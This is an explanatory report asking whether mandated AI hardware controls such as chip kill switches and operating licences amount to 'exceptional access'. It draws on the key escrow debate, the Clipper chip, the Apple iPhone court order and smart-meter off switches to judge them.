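# Which Mandated AI Safety Mechanisms Amount to Exceptional Access

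## What exceptional access is and why key escrow was criticised

Exceptional access is a built-in way for a party other than a system's user or operator to reach data the system protects. The term is used in a dispute over encryption that began in the United States in the 1990s. In 1993 the government proposed key escrow, in which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys to encrypted telephone calls so that police with a court order could listen in. A group of computer scientists and cryptographers set out the technical case against such schemes in 1997 and again, with some new members, in 2015.

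The dispute has since spread to artificial intelligence. Laws and proposals would require AI companies and chipmakers to build in shutdown switches, location checks, usage meters, watermarks and reporting, and opponents often describe these as a repeat of key escrow. The chipmaker NVIDIA made the comparison for kill switches in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, rejects it for location checks. Exceptional access covers a shutdown switch only if its meaning is extended from reaching data to controlling a machine, and the strength of the comparison depends largely on whether the old objections still apply under that broader meaning.

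### Keys, signatures and attestation

Encryption scrambles a message using a mathematical procedure that depends on a secret number, the key. Anyone with the right key can recover the original text, called the plaintext, but recovery is practically impossible for anyone else. In the simplest arrangement, the sender and receiver share a single key, called a symmetric key. In public-key encryption, each person has a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the owner's private key can decrypt it. Programs often combine the two methods by encrypting the message with a new symmetric key, encrypting that key with the receiver's public key, and sending the encrypted message and encrypted key together.

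A digital signature uses the key pair the other way round. The owner computes a value from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the value fits the message. The signature does not hide the message, but a valid one shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since. This is why software companies sign their updates and many devices refuse an update without a valid signature. A thief who steals a signing key can issue messages in the owner's name but cannot use the key to read anyone's secrets.

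Attestation is a signed statement by a device about itself, such as its identity or the software it runs. Typically the manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip, where even the chip's owner cannot easily extract it. The chip computes a short fingerprint of its software and signs it with this key, and a remote party compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. The research organisation RAND describes one use in *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. An isolated area of a computer handles sensitive work and keeps the data encrypted in memory, so that both the work and the data stay safe even if an attacker has taken over the operating system. Attestation lets a remote customer check that the isolated area is genuine, but does not by itself let the customer change anything inside it.

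### The Clipper chip

The US government announced its escrow chip, Clipper, on 16 April 1993. The chip was meant to give telephone users strong encryption without ending wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed the encryption algorithm, and the government kept it secret so that nobody could build a version without the escrow feature. In 1994, Denning and Smid described how the chip worked in *Key Escrowing Today*. Miles Smid managed the programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had served as an outside reviewer.

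Each chip carried a 32-bit identifier and an 80-bit key of its own, the device unique key. It also carried a family key, which all the chips had in common. Technicians programmed the chips in batches in a guarded room, while officers from two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury, looked on. A workstation mixed random numbers from both agents to generate each chip's key, and then split the key in two. It drew a random 80-bit string as one component and computed the other so that

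device unique key = component 1 XOR component 2.

XOR, or exclusive-or, compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. Because the components are random, a person who holds only one learns nothing about the key, and every possible key remains equally likely. The workstation encrypted the components and wrote them to floppy disks, and each agent's officers took their own set back to double-locked safes. NIST's *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) used "escrow" in the dictionary sense, in which a third person holds a thing and hands it over only when someone meets a condition. Here the condition was proof of legal authority to tap that particular device.

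To make a secure call, each party pressed a button on a box between the handset and the telephone, and the two boxes agreed on a new 80-bit session key. The chip in each box then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which was included only for a government agent who might be listening. The field contained the session key encrypted under the sending chip's own key (80 bits), that chip's identifier (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), all encrypted again under the family key. The receiving chip verified the checksum but did not need the session key in the field because it already had it.

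If police with a court order tapped a line and found the call encrypted, they passed it through a decrypt processor, a PC with a special board and a copy of the family key. The processor decrypted the outer layer of the field and displayed the chip's identifier. The police sent the identifier to both escrow agents with a certificate of their legal authority, and a government attorney had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful. Two officers from each agent then carried disks to the listening post, checked the processor's serial number against the request, and loaded the key components. The processor combined these into the chip's key, which it could use to recover each call's session key and decrypt both sides of the conversation, including calls taped earlier in the wiretap. When the order expired, the police had to erase the chip's key and confirm this to both agents.

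The chip's key never changed, so a copy of it could decrypt every call on that device, including calls outside the warrant's dates. Only procedural rules limited police to those dates. Denning and Smid listed many safeguards, including split knowledge, two-person control and audit logs, but explicitly declined to estimate how well they would work. When they wrote, the agents had not yet released any operational keys. The couriers with floppy disks were also a temporary measure. In the planned final system, the agents would send key components electronically, and police would be able to decrypt within two hours of presenting a valid certificate.

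In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in the Clipper chip's law enforcement access field, using a prototype card with a related chip. The field's checksum was only 16 bits long, so a user could try made-up fields until one passed. This took 65,536 tries on average, or about 42 minutes by Denning and Smid's estimate. The receiving chip would then accept the message, but the police would get nothing from the field. The attack let a user keep the government's encryption without the escrow, though it did not expose anyone's calls to strangers. Denning and Smid replied that the attack was too slow for a live telephone call and that production cards could lock after too many invalid fields.

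Clipper was voluntary and never widely used. Later proposals moved the keys to private companies, and the government used export controls to promote them, but it had given up by 2000. Its reasons are still disputed. In *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, Jarvis and Martin interviewed people from the original dispute in early 2021 and concluded that the deciding factor was commercial. Industry had warned that escrow would hold back the growth of US technology companies abroad. Only about a fifth of the 55 people they approached agreed to talk, so the finding rests on roughly a dozen people's memories of events 25 years earlier. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that the technical criticism alone led the government to give up.

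### The case for access

The 2015 critics credited the phrase "exceptional access" to a 1996 National Academies report on cryptography policy, where it appears in *Needs for Access to Encrypted Information*. The report uses the phrase for cases where someone with proper authority needs to read encrypted data and has a way to do so, with "exceptional" meaning the opposite of "routine". It covers governments with a warrant or court order, employers who need an absent employee's files, and users who have lost their own keys. The term was originally neutral, and the last of these uses involves no outsider's interest, but the later argument is almost entirely about governments.

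The same committee recorded the FBI's reasons for wanting access. Bureau officials testified that wiretaps were often the only way to prevent or solve the gravest crimes, citing examples such as a Chicago gang's plan to shoot down an airliner and the investigation of the spy Aldrich Ames. A wiretap gives a jury the defendant's own words, whereas a defence lawyer can attack an informant as a criminal who has made a deal. Federal and state courts together issued only about 1,000 wiretap orders a year, with some 2,500 conversations per order. The committee thought encrypted files might hurt the police more than encrypted calls, since seized records figure in far more cases. In a classified 1992 report quoted by Jarvis and Martin, the FBI warned of "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities".

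James Comey, then director of the FBI, renewed the case for access in 2014, when encryption had become a standard feature of phones and messaging services. He asked for a "front door", with clear legal rules and court orders, and argued that engineers would do better to plan for interception while designing a product than to improvise it after the police asked for access. David Cameron, the British prime minister, said in January 2015 that the country should not allow a means of communication that the state could not read even with a signed warrant. Comey's point about design is a serious one, because a planned route with published rules does sound safer than an improvised one, and the critics had to show why planning would not be enough.

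### The 1997 report on key recovery

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1997), in *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*, examined how giving the state the ability to listen would weaken security, not whether the state ought to listen. The eleven authors included Blaze and the public-key cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest. Instead of assessing each scheme separately, they argued that every system that met the government's requirements had two elements. The first was a mechanism "external to the primary means of encryption and decryption" that gave a third party "covert access to the plaintext". The second was "a highly sensitive secret key (or collection of keys)" that somebody had to guard for a long time. Splitting the key or spreading it over many agents did not remove either element.

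They argue that secrecy does harm of its own. When a company recovers a file that an employee has encrypted, it has no reason to hide the fact, and the employee will notice if something is wrong. Police want access that the key's owner cannot see, so the person with the most reason to object to a mistaken or fraudulent request never hears of it.

An insider may sell the guarded key or give it up under blackmail, and because it opens so much, outsiders will spend heavily to steal it. The people who guard it must also answer requests quickly. Over 17,000 law enforcement agencies in the United States alone might ask for keys, and US rules at the time allowed two hours, day or night, to check who was asking, whether the court order was real and which data it covered. Officials would have to prove their identity with an electronic key, and a thief who stole one could forge requests for many others.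 Splitting keys between agents helps, but it at least doubles the agents' costs, and the parts must still be combined quickly, which creates a whole key that thieves could target.

Abelson and colleagues also thought the theft of a recovery agent's key would be far worse than the theft of a signing key from a certification authority, a body that vouches by signature that a public key belongs to a particular person. The direct damage from a stolen signing key is that the thief can forge certificates, whereas a stolen recovery key may expose the secrets of every user of that agent.

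Nobody had run a key escrow system at scale in 1997, so the report relies more on engineering judgement than on observed failures. It does note that researchers had found several flaws in Clipper's standard since 1993, even though the NSA, perhaps the most capable cryptographic organisation in the world, had designed it. Blaze's attack is good evidence that escrow is hard to build correctly. It is weaker evidence that escrow will let outsiders read messages, because the attack let users evade police access.

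### The arguments of *Keys Under Doormats*

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) came eighteen years later, when there were real break-ins to discuss. It makes four independent arguments, three technical and one political.

Exceptional access would reverse good security practice. The obvious way to build it is to encrypt each message's symmetric key twice, once for the receiver and once for an escrow agent. Anyone who obtains the agent's private key can then read every message that ever used it. Security engineers had been moving towards forward secrecy, in which two computers agree on a new key for each session and delete it afterwards, so that someone who breaks in later cannot read earlier traffic. If the police want to be able to read a year of past messages, someone must keep the keys for that year, which puts all those messages at risk. Many systems also use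 a single temporary key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so an agency that holds the key can forge messages as well as read them.

Critics also objected to the complexity of exceptional access. Each new feature can interact with others in ways nobody foresaw, and exceptional access would have to work in the products of hundreds of thousands of developers. Because the police would use it in secret, it would also be hard to test. When the NSA examined telephone switches with mandatory wiretap features, it found security problems in every one that manufacturers had submitted. In Greece, Vodafone's supplier added interception functions during an upgrade in 2003. Vodafone had not bought these functions, so it lacked the auditing tools that went with them. Someone switched them on and for ten months listened to about 100 senior members of the government, including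 the prime minister. Vodafone found out only because some text messages were not delivered, and the culprit was still unknown in 2015.

A third argument is that exceptional access creates concentrated targets. If one set of credentials opens everything, a thief who takes it has the same privileges as the police. Such a valuable secret is usually kept offline or divided among several holders, but the demand for fast access makes both impractical. Clipper's designers meant to replace its slow system of couriers and safes, although that system gave better protection. Abelson and colleagues cited the recent theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management, on which many other agencies relied, and Chinese hackers' entry into Google's database of surveillance targets. People with authorised access can also misuse it. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping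 of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006 for money.

Exceptional access also raises jurisdictional problems that better cryptography would not solve. *Keys Under Doormats* suggests that deciding which governments get access may be the greatest obstacle. If Britain can compel a developer to provide access, so can China, and a British company with users in China would have to decide whether to comply. Requiring every phone sold in the United States to have a key for the American government would not affect phones that travellers bring with them, and criminals could buy their software from a country that does not cooperate.

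The Greek and Italian cases are the most persuasive evidence in the paper because they are real abuses of access built in for lawful use. However, they involved wiretap functions in telephone networks, not escrowed keys. The paper acknowledges this and argues that its analysis applies to any built-in route to plaintext.

*Keys Under Doormats* is weaker in answering the police's case for access. It accepted lawful surveillance orders but objected that Comey had published no specification that engineers could examine. It also cited a 1992 FBI forecast that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps would be intelligible. That did not happen, and by 2015 the police had better means of surveillance than ever. But the failed forecast does not show how much encrypted phones hindered investigators twenty years later, and the paper offered no measurement to support its claim that the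 gains from access were "at best minor and tactical". It showed that nobody could guarantee access for the police alone, but engineering cannot determine how much crime-solving is worth giving up for that reason.

### From secret data to running machines

All these arguments concern the secrecy of data, where the harm is that the wrong person reads something or uses a shared key to forge a message. Most of the mechanisms that legislators and researchers now propose for AI concern whether a system runs. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, describes a design in which thousands of small security blocks across a chip each check for an up-to-date authorisation, without which the chip does not work. Nobody obtains any plaintext, and a stolen key exposes no old messages, so the argument from forward secrecy mostly does not apply. The argument from concentrated targets still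 applies, in a different form, because a thief might authorise chips that ought to be off, or perhaps switch off chips that ought to be on.

The change also undermines the 1997 ranking of damage. A forged signature was then considered less harmful than the exposure of everyone's secrets, but for a machine that obeys signed commands, forgery may be the worst thing that can happen. *Keys Under Doormats* touches on this in a footnote, noting that the malware Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on code-signing keys from legitimate companies.

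Some of the practical obstacles may be smaller for AI. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with four earlier technologies and urged caution about using encryption governance as a model. Vermeer argued that governments can control physical things much more easily than non-physical ones. Encryption software crossed borders freely, while large AI systems need a great deal of hardware.

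Abelson and colleagues came close to the question of control only once, in a two-sentence comparison that involves no secret data. They wrote that guaranteeing access for the police was rather like requiring all aeroplanes to be controllable from the ground. This might be welcome during a hijacking, but the complexity, cost, number of countries involved and risks were so great that nobody took the idea seriously.

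## How to tell whether a mechanism gives outsiders power over a system

By 2010, energy companies in Europe and the United States were starting to install hundreds of millions of "smart" electricity meters. Each had a switch that could cut off the supply remotely, mainly so that the company could move customers in arrears to prepayment. Ross Anderson, who had co-written the 1997 report on key escrow, studied the consequences with Fuloria, a colleague at the University of Cambridge. In *Who controls the off switch?*, they extended the critique of key escrow from secret data to running machines, and told designers to revisit the key escrow debate for lessons on managing keys.

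### Which objections carry over from secrecy to control

In the paper's worst case, an attacker takes over the computer that controls a country's meters and orders every meter to cut the supply. A second command changes the meters' cryptographic keys so that the company can't switch them back on. Millions of homes stay without power for days or weeks while people wire around their meters by hand. The attack was hypothetical, but 47 million British meters were due for replacement, according to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Who controls the off switch?* (2010), a blog post announcing the paper.

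The forward secrecy objection does not apply to an off switch, because an off switch does not protect old messages. But an attacker who gains control of one can still do lasting damage. In the meter scenario, the attacker prolongs a brief intrusion by changing the keys.

The 1997 complaint about covert use is also weaker here, because a household notices at once when its lights go out. But theft of the key may stay hidden until the thief uses it. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who co-wrote the 2015 report, objected to large escrow systems partly because "there's no detection system for key theft" (quoted in Schneier 2018, *Ray Ozzie's Encryption Backdoor*). A command that slowed a machine by a few per cent would also be much harder to notice than one that stopped it.

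Complexity is as much a problem for mechanisms that let outsiders control a system as for those that let them read its data. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a well-known software designer, proposed CLEAR, a way for police to unlock phones. The phone would encrypt its own unlocking key so that only the maker could read it, and show the result as a square barcode. Police would photograph the barcode and send it to the maker, who would return the key. Steven Bellovin, who also co-wrote both key escrow reports, recounts in *An Evaluation of the Ozzie Proposal* that Ozzie showed the design to a group including serious security experts, and none of them saw anything wrong with the protocol. Some months later Eran Tromer found a flaw while listening to a talk about it. An attacker could make a second phone display the target phone's barcode and get the police to request the second phone's key. The maker's reply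 would then unlock the target phone. A similar mix-up could also send a stop command, or permission to run, to the wrong machine.

Mistakes in hardware are also hard to fix. Abelson and colleagues warned in 2015 that repairing security faults in devices already in use is expensive and often infeasible. Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that if a faulty update disables 100 internet routers, technicians can reload them in a few hours, but the same fault in 8 million meters would be a catastrophe, even without an attacker.

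The objection to concentrated targets also applies to control mechanisms, but these allow better defences because many decisions to restrict a machine can wait. The police, by contrast, wanted escrowed keys too quickly for the safest kinds of storage. Anderson and Fuloria suggested that a meter should warn its customer and wait about fourteen days before switching to prepayment, so that people would notice a mass attack before it took effect. They also considered requiring two companies, or a company and the regulator, to agree before anyone could take over another company's meters, and limiting such takeovers to a few thousand a day. At 5,000 a day, an attacker would need more than two years to reach four million customers. A company trying to rescue those customers would need just as long, unless the regulator could lift the limit. All these defences add delay, and a two-week delay would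 make a switch useless for stopping something in an emergency.

*Delay Makes a Difference* (2013) describes another danger, which has no counterpart in wiretapping. An attacker might disturb the frequency of the whole grid by switching many meters off and on together.

Rival governments may be a bigger problem when a mechanism gives control. Bellovin asked whether China would be happy for American companies to hold the keys to phones, and whether the United States would accept the reverse. A foreign state that held the key to a country's meters could cut off that country's electricity. The problem also arises within a country. Britain planned to route commands to meters through a central government system, and Anderson and Fuloria pointed out that a future government could use it to black out families who missed an energy-saving target, though they saw no immediate threat.

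### Five questions

This report combines these arguments into the five questions below to compare AI mechanisms on the same terms. The critics of key escrow did not propose these questions as a test. The operator is whoever runs the chip, phone or model. An outsider is anyone else, such as a government, a manufacturer or a licensing body.

1. Can an outsider read the system's contents or change how it runs? A read-only mechanism tells an outsider something about the system. A control mechanism lets an outsider stop, slow or alter it.
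2. Does it work without the operator doing anything at that moment? If so, the outsider has direct technical power. An outsider who must command the operator to act, and can only punish a refusal, has power by legal order.
3. Does it rest on a standing credential? This is a long-lived secret, such as a signing key, that gives its power to whoever holds it, including a thief.
4. How many systems does one credential reach?
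5. Can the operator see the mechanism at work, refuse it or remove it?

The answers for Clipper are the worst possible on nearly all of these questions. The government could read calls without any help from the caller, using chip keys that never changed, and the caller had no way to tell. Only the fourth answer is mixed, because each chip's key decrypted the calls of only one telephone, but a thief who copied the key stores of both escrow agents could have decrypted calls from every telephone in the scheme.

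The first two answers determine whether an outsider has power over the system. The third and fourth show how much a thief could gain, and the fifth shows how far the operator can protect itself. The answers can't be added into a score, because a good answer to one question may not make up for a bad answer to another. For instance, if one stolen key can stop a whole country's machines, a clear record of each use does little to limit the damage.

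An invented example shows what the fourth question measures. Take a million chips. In one design a single credential can switch off all of them. In the other, a thousand operators each hold a switch for their own thousand chips. Suppose every holder has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its credential to a thief, and that the thefts are independent. The expected number of chips exposed in a year is then the same in both designs:

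single credential: 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000

thousand switches: 1,000 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 10,000

However, the losses are spread very differently across years. With the single credential, a theft happens in one year in 100, and the thief gets all million chips. With a thousand switches, thieves take about ten a year, each controlling a thousand chips, and they take more than twenty in fewer than one year in 500. An economy can work around losing 20,000 chips much more easily than losing a million at once.

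The sums leave out several factors. A central holder might guard its credential ten times as well, which would cut the expected loss to 1,000 chips, but a prize a thousand times bigger would also attract more determined thieves. If all thousand operators ran the same faulty software, the thefts would not be independent, because one attack might open every switch. In the second design no outsider holds a switch, so the answer to the second question changes along with the fourth.

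### The 2016 order to Apple

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI obtained an iPhone that one of them had used for work, but the phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes. In its *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California required Apple to turn off the erasure, let the FBI enter guesses electronically, and remove the added delay between guesses. The order suggested that Apple do this with a signed software file that carried the phone's unique identifier and would run only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI entered guesses remotely.

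The case involved two outsiders with different kinds of power. iPhones run only software that Apple has signed, so Apple held a standing credential that gave it direct technical power over every iPhone, including this one. The FBI had no such power and sought legal power over Apple through a court order. The phone's owner, San Bernardino County, had agreed to the search. Apple was able to refuse, and it told the court that "this is not a case about one isolated iPhone" (quoted in MacRumors, *Apple Files Official Motion to Vacate Court Order*, 2016). The judge never ruled on Apple's objections. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Search of an Apple iPhone*, the government withdrew on 28 March after getting into the phone without Apple, and the judge cancelled the order the next day.

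The U.S. Department of Justice argued in the *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) that the file would endanger nobody else, because anyone who stole it and altered it to run on another phone would break the signature, and that phone would reject it. The department added that Apple already guarded its source code and signing key, and "if Apple can guard them, it can guard this".

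Susan Landau, a cybersecurity professor and another of the 2015 critics, accepted these facts but thought the danger lay elsewhere. In *Testimony for House Judiciary Committee Hearing on The Encryption Tightrope*, Landau (2016) predicted that the order would be the first of many. Prosecutors in Manhattan alone had about 111 phone search warrants that they could not carry out, and each phone would need its own signed file. Apple signed updates rarely, so several senior people could examine each one. If signing became routine, a junior employee would process requests from a web form, and a criminal or foreign spy might slip in a false one. Landau also expected Russia and China to demand the same software once it existed.

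The government had the stronger argument about a single phone. Landau's concern was that Apple's process would decay by the hundredth phone, and her case is more convincing there, but the lawsuit ended before anyone could find out whether she was right.

In a footnote to its brief, the government went further. It had not asked for Apple's source code and signing key because it thought Apple would like that even less, but it offered to take them instead if Apple wanted to save its programmers the work. With the key, the FBI could have signed software for any iPhone without Apple's help, which is the kind of direct technical power that key escrow would have given. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, noted that the same demand could reach almost any networked device that trusts signed updates. The brief therefore contained both a legal order that left the key with Apple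 and an alternative close to Clipper, and the difference between them was who would hold the key.

### California's lock for stolen phones

California passed a law in 2014 to deter phone theft. The law, in the Business and Professions Code (*2017 California Code*), requires smartphones made from July 2015 onward and sold in the state to come with a lock that can stop an unauthorised person from using them. The phone prompts its owner to turn the lock on during setup. The lock must be reversible, survive a factory reset and leave emergency calls working. Only the owner or someone the owner chooses may turn it off, and the owner may do so at any time.

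This is a control mechanism because it changes how the phone runs, but the fifth answer is about as good as it could be. The owner can see the lock, undo it and refuse to have it. The second answer is less clear. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2014), a digital rights group, complained that the bill did not state who could activate the switch. Attackers or the police might use it too, and few people change a default setting. EFF called the result a backdoor. Part of this worry applies to the final law, which limits who may turn the feature off but does not specify who may trigger it. The law also allows government agencies to request that a phone be cut off this way, subject to another state law that restricts such requests.

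The mobile industry's trade group, CTIA, had made a stronger objection to an earlier idea, a permanent kill message. It told regulators that every network operator would have to know the message, so it could not stay secret, and that hackers could use it to disable the phones of defence and police officials, Computerworld reported. In the terms of the test, the message would have been a single, widely shared credential that could permanently disable any phone. The California law avoided the worst of this by making the lock reversible and optional. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung eventually dropped their opposition, according to the bill's sponsor, cited in eWeek's *Smartphones to Get Kill Switches in California to Deter Theft*. Even NVIDIA, when it attacked kill switches for chips, made an exception for "optional software features, controlled by the user".

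EFF's remaining worry is fair, because if the owner's command travels through the maker's servers, the maker may be able to send the same command without being asked. Owners who don't use the opt-out have to rely on the maker not to do so.

### The signing keys that vendors already hold

Makers of phones, computers and chips already sign updates that can change how their products work. Under the test, a vendor whose updates install automatically has direct technical power, through a standing credential that may reach many millions of devices. Owners can often delay or decline an update, but few can check what is in it. One objection to the whole critique is that vendors already hold this power without disaster, so a mandate to build in one more signed command adds nothing new. The Justice Department reasoned this way about Apple, as did Ozzie about CLEAR.

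Bellovin replied that vendors use their signing keys a few times a year, on dates they choose, and can take precautions each time, whereas they would need a key for police requests many times a day. The same reasoning applies to control. If, for illustration, a million chips each needed a newly signed permission every month, the vendor would have to issue 12 million signatures a year. No committee could examine each one, so a computer that was always connected would have to sign them.

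Even now, vendors do not always keep their keys safe. In February 2022 a criminal group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and later published files that included two of the company's code-signing certificates. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that they had expired in 2014 and 2018, yet Windows still accepted them for drivers, the programs that connect a computer to its hardware. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* reported that researchers found malicious software carrying NVIDIA's signature within days. Abelson and colleagues had already described a similar loss from 2011, when thieves stole the secret seeds behind customers' login tokens from the security company RSA.

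The NVIDIA theft is good evidence that a leading chip vendor can lose a signing key and that a stolen key may stay useful long after it should have expired. It is weaker evidence about remote control of chips, because the thieves could use the certificates to sign Windows software but still had to get that software onto each victim's computer. They could not use the certificates to send a command to every NVIDIA chip. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reports that the thieves, Lapsus$, demanded that NVIDIA remove its limits on cryptocurrency mining with some of its graphics cards, so a restriction built into a chip had given them a reason to attack the vendor.

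The "nothing new" objection is partly right. A rule requiring a vendor to use its existing key on rare occasions would add little to the power the vendor already has. A mandate adds more if it makes the vendor use the key constantly, gives a copy to someone else, or stops the owner from declining updates. Requiring a built-in stop command also adds something, because a thief with the key could use that command instead of having to write and test harmful software.

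### When a reading triggers a restriction

Smart meters also measure household electricity use, which is intrusive even without an off switch. Anderson and Fuloria noted that detailed readings can reveal when people eat and which television programmes they watch. But measurement alone doesn't give outsiders control over the supply. Mike Davis, a security consultant whose team had hacked into meters, said in Electricity Forum's *Experts fear hacking of new smart meters*, "Were it telemetry only, then the only compromise is privacy." He added that a remote disconnect made the meter a more attractive target.

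Sastry, Heim and colleagues make a similar division for AI chips in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They distinguish "visibility" measures, such as a chip registry, which help regulators see who is developing and using AI, from "enforcement" measures, such as remote restrictions built into hardware, which make people comply. They warn that visibility measures can leak commercial secrets.

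A read-only mechanism becomes a control mechanism when its result automatically triggers a restriction. Anyone who can falsify or block the reading can then stop the machine without stealing the key to an off switch. This can easily happen with prepayment meters. Anderson and Fuloria preferred to deal with shortages by announcing a very high price rather than cutting people off, because customers could then decide for themselves. But on a prepayment meter, the high price would soon use up the customer's credit, and the meter would automatically cut off the supply. They listed a command to raise the tariff among those "functionally equivalent to switch-off", even though the message contains only a price.

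For this reason, the test has to cover the whole chain, from the measurement to its last automatic consequence. If a person reviews the reading and decides what to do, the measurement stays read-only, and the outsider's power depends on what that person can do next. If an official approves every restriction without reviewing it, the restrictions are effectively automatic.

### Whether the term still fits

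It is fair to object that "exceptional access" means reading protected data, and that using the term for an off switch attaches Clipper's bad reputation to a different kind of mechanism. Someone who switches off a chip learns no secrets, the operator notices, and the chip can usually be turned back on. The wider meaning also covers automatic updates, and therefore nearly every phone and computer on sale, so the term might seem too broad to distinguish anything.

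The argument for the wider meaning is that a remote off switch can have the same arrangement the 1997 report objected to, with both an outside route and a closely guarded secret. But as the objection to the wider meaning implies, showing that a switch is exceptional access in this sense does not make every finding about key escrow true of it. The test should also count software updates, because a vendor that can replace the software on millions of phones has great power over them. An outsider's power over a system can be dangerous and still worth having. Landau feared what would happen if police requests made the signing of updates routine, but also called automatic security updates one of the greatest improvements in the security of consumer devices.

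## Chips that an outside party can disable

An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops or slows down. Researchers proposed such licences for AI chips mainly to help enforce US export controls, because a seller has no control over its chips after they leave the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia and ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller. The smuggler installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped them to China. If those chips had needed a new licence every few weeks, the issuer could have stopped renewing their licences.

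### How an operating licence works

The party that signs licences (the issuer) holds a private key, and every chip holds the matching public key. In the version that uses random numbers, a renewal has six steps.

1. The chip generates a new random number.
2. The operator sends the number to the issuer, over the internet or, from an isolated data centre, on a disk.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a short message containing the random number and an allowance, such as a number of operations.
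4. The operator loads this signed message, the licence, into the chip.
5. The chip checks the signature against the public key and the random number against its own. If both are correct, it adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops, or slows down, until it receives a new licence.

The random number prevents the operator from using a licence twice, because an old licence contains an old number. Suppose a licence allows 10^21 operations and the chip performs 10^15 a second:

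10^21 ÷ 10^15 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A chip idle half the time would take about 23 days to use up the same licence, because the meter counts operations, not time. A training run of 10^26 operations on 10,000 such chips would last at least 116 days and use ten licences per chip, so the issuer could halt the run by refusing any of the nine renewals.

Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed the scheme in January 2024 under the name "offline licensing". The chip checks the licence itself, without a network connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttle that restricts the chip when the meter runs out. The throttle need not stop the chip completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, reports that an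 unlicensed chip in RAND's version would fall back to 1 per cent of its performance.

RAND's scheme is a proposal, but it resembles a commercial product, Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. The product shows that a chipmaker can sell locked hardware and control it with licences. It is much weaker evidence that such locks are secure, because a company that wants an extra feature usually finds it easier to buy a licence than to attack the chip in a laboratory. A smuggler can't buy a licence, and so has more reason to attack the chip.

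CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), published the same month, proposed licences that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. A dedicated security module on each data-centre chip would block the chip unless it had a current licence and up-to-date firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the hardware. The issuer could withhold renewal from an operator who had obtained the chips illegally or refused a legally required check. CNAS found that existing AI chips had some of the necessary parts and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to add the rest, mostly because of the work on physical security.

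The quickest way to let an outside party disable chips would be to update chips that already exist. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a licence check that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each licence is valid for one chip, carries a serial number and allows a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10^15 cycles, or about 7.7 days at 1.5 billion cycles a second. The chip records each licence's serial number and then accepts only higher ones, so this version does not need random numbers.

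The record of used licences must be in memory that the operator cannot rewrite. One option is a row of fuses that the chip can burn but not restore, though Petrie thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would cover a little over three years of 11.6-day licences. For chips without suitable memory, Petrie suggested requesting fresh authorisation, with a random number, every time the chip starts.

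Petrie did not build the mechanism, but estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six months. Judging by NVIDIA's public documents, its H100 chip seemed to have the most important security features already, and Petrie expected the work to be simpler than adding the cryptocurrency mining limits that NVIDIA put on some graphics cards in 2021. That comparison suggests the programming may be manageable, but outsiders could not see enough of the chip's design to make a firm estimate.

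### Thousands of locks on one chip

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's later design, in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, spreads the check over thousands of security blocks inside the chip. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. Each block also does a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data within the chip, and stops when its allowance runs out. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

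Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. The public key is part of the wiring, and the main design stores no secret on the chip for an attacker to extract. Petrie also sketches blocks that use other methods, in case someone breaks the public-key algorithm. Some of these rely on a secret that the issuer also holds, so the issuer would have to store secrets for every chip, much as Clipper's escrow agents did. However, a thief could use these secrets only to unlock chips, not to read anything.

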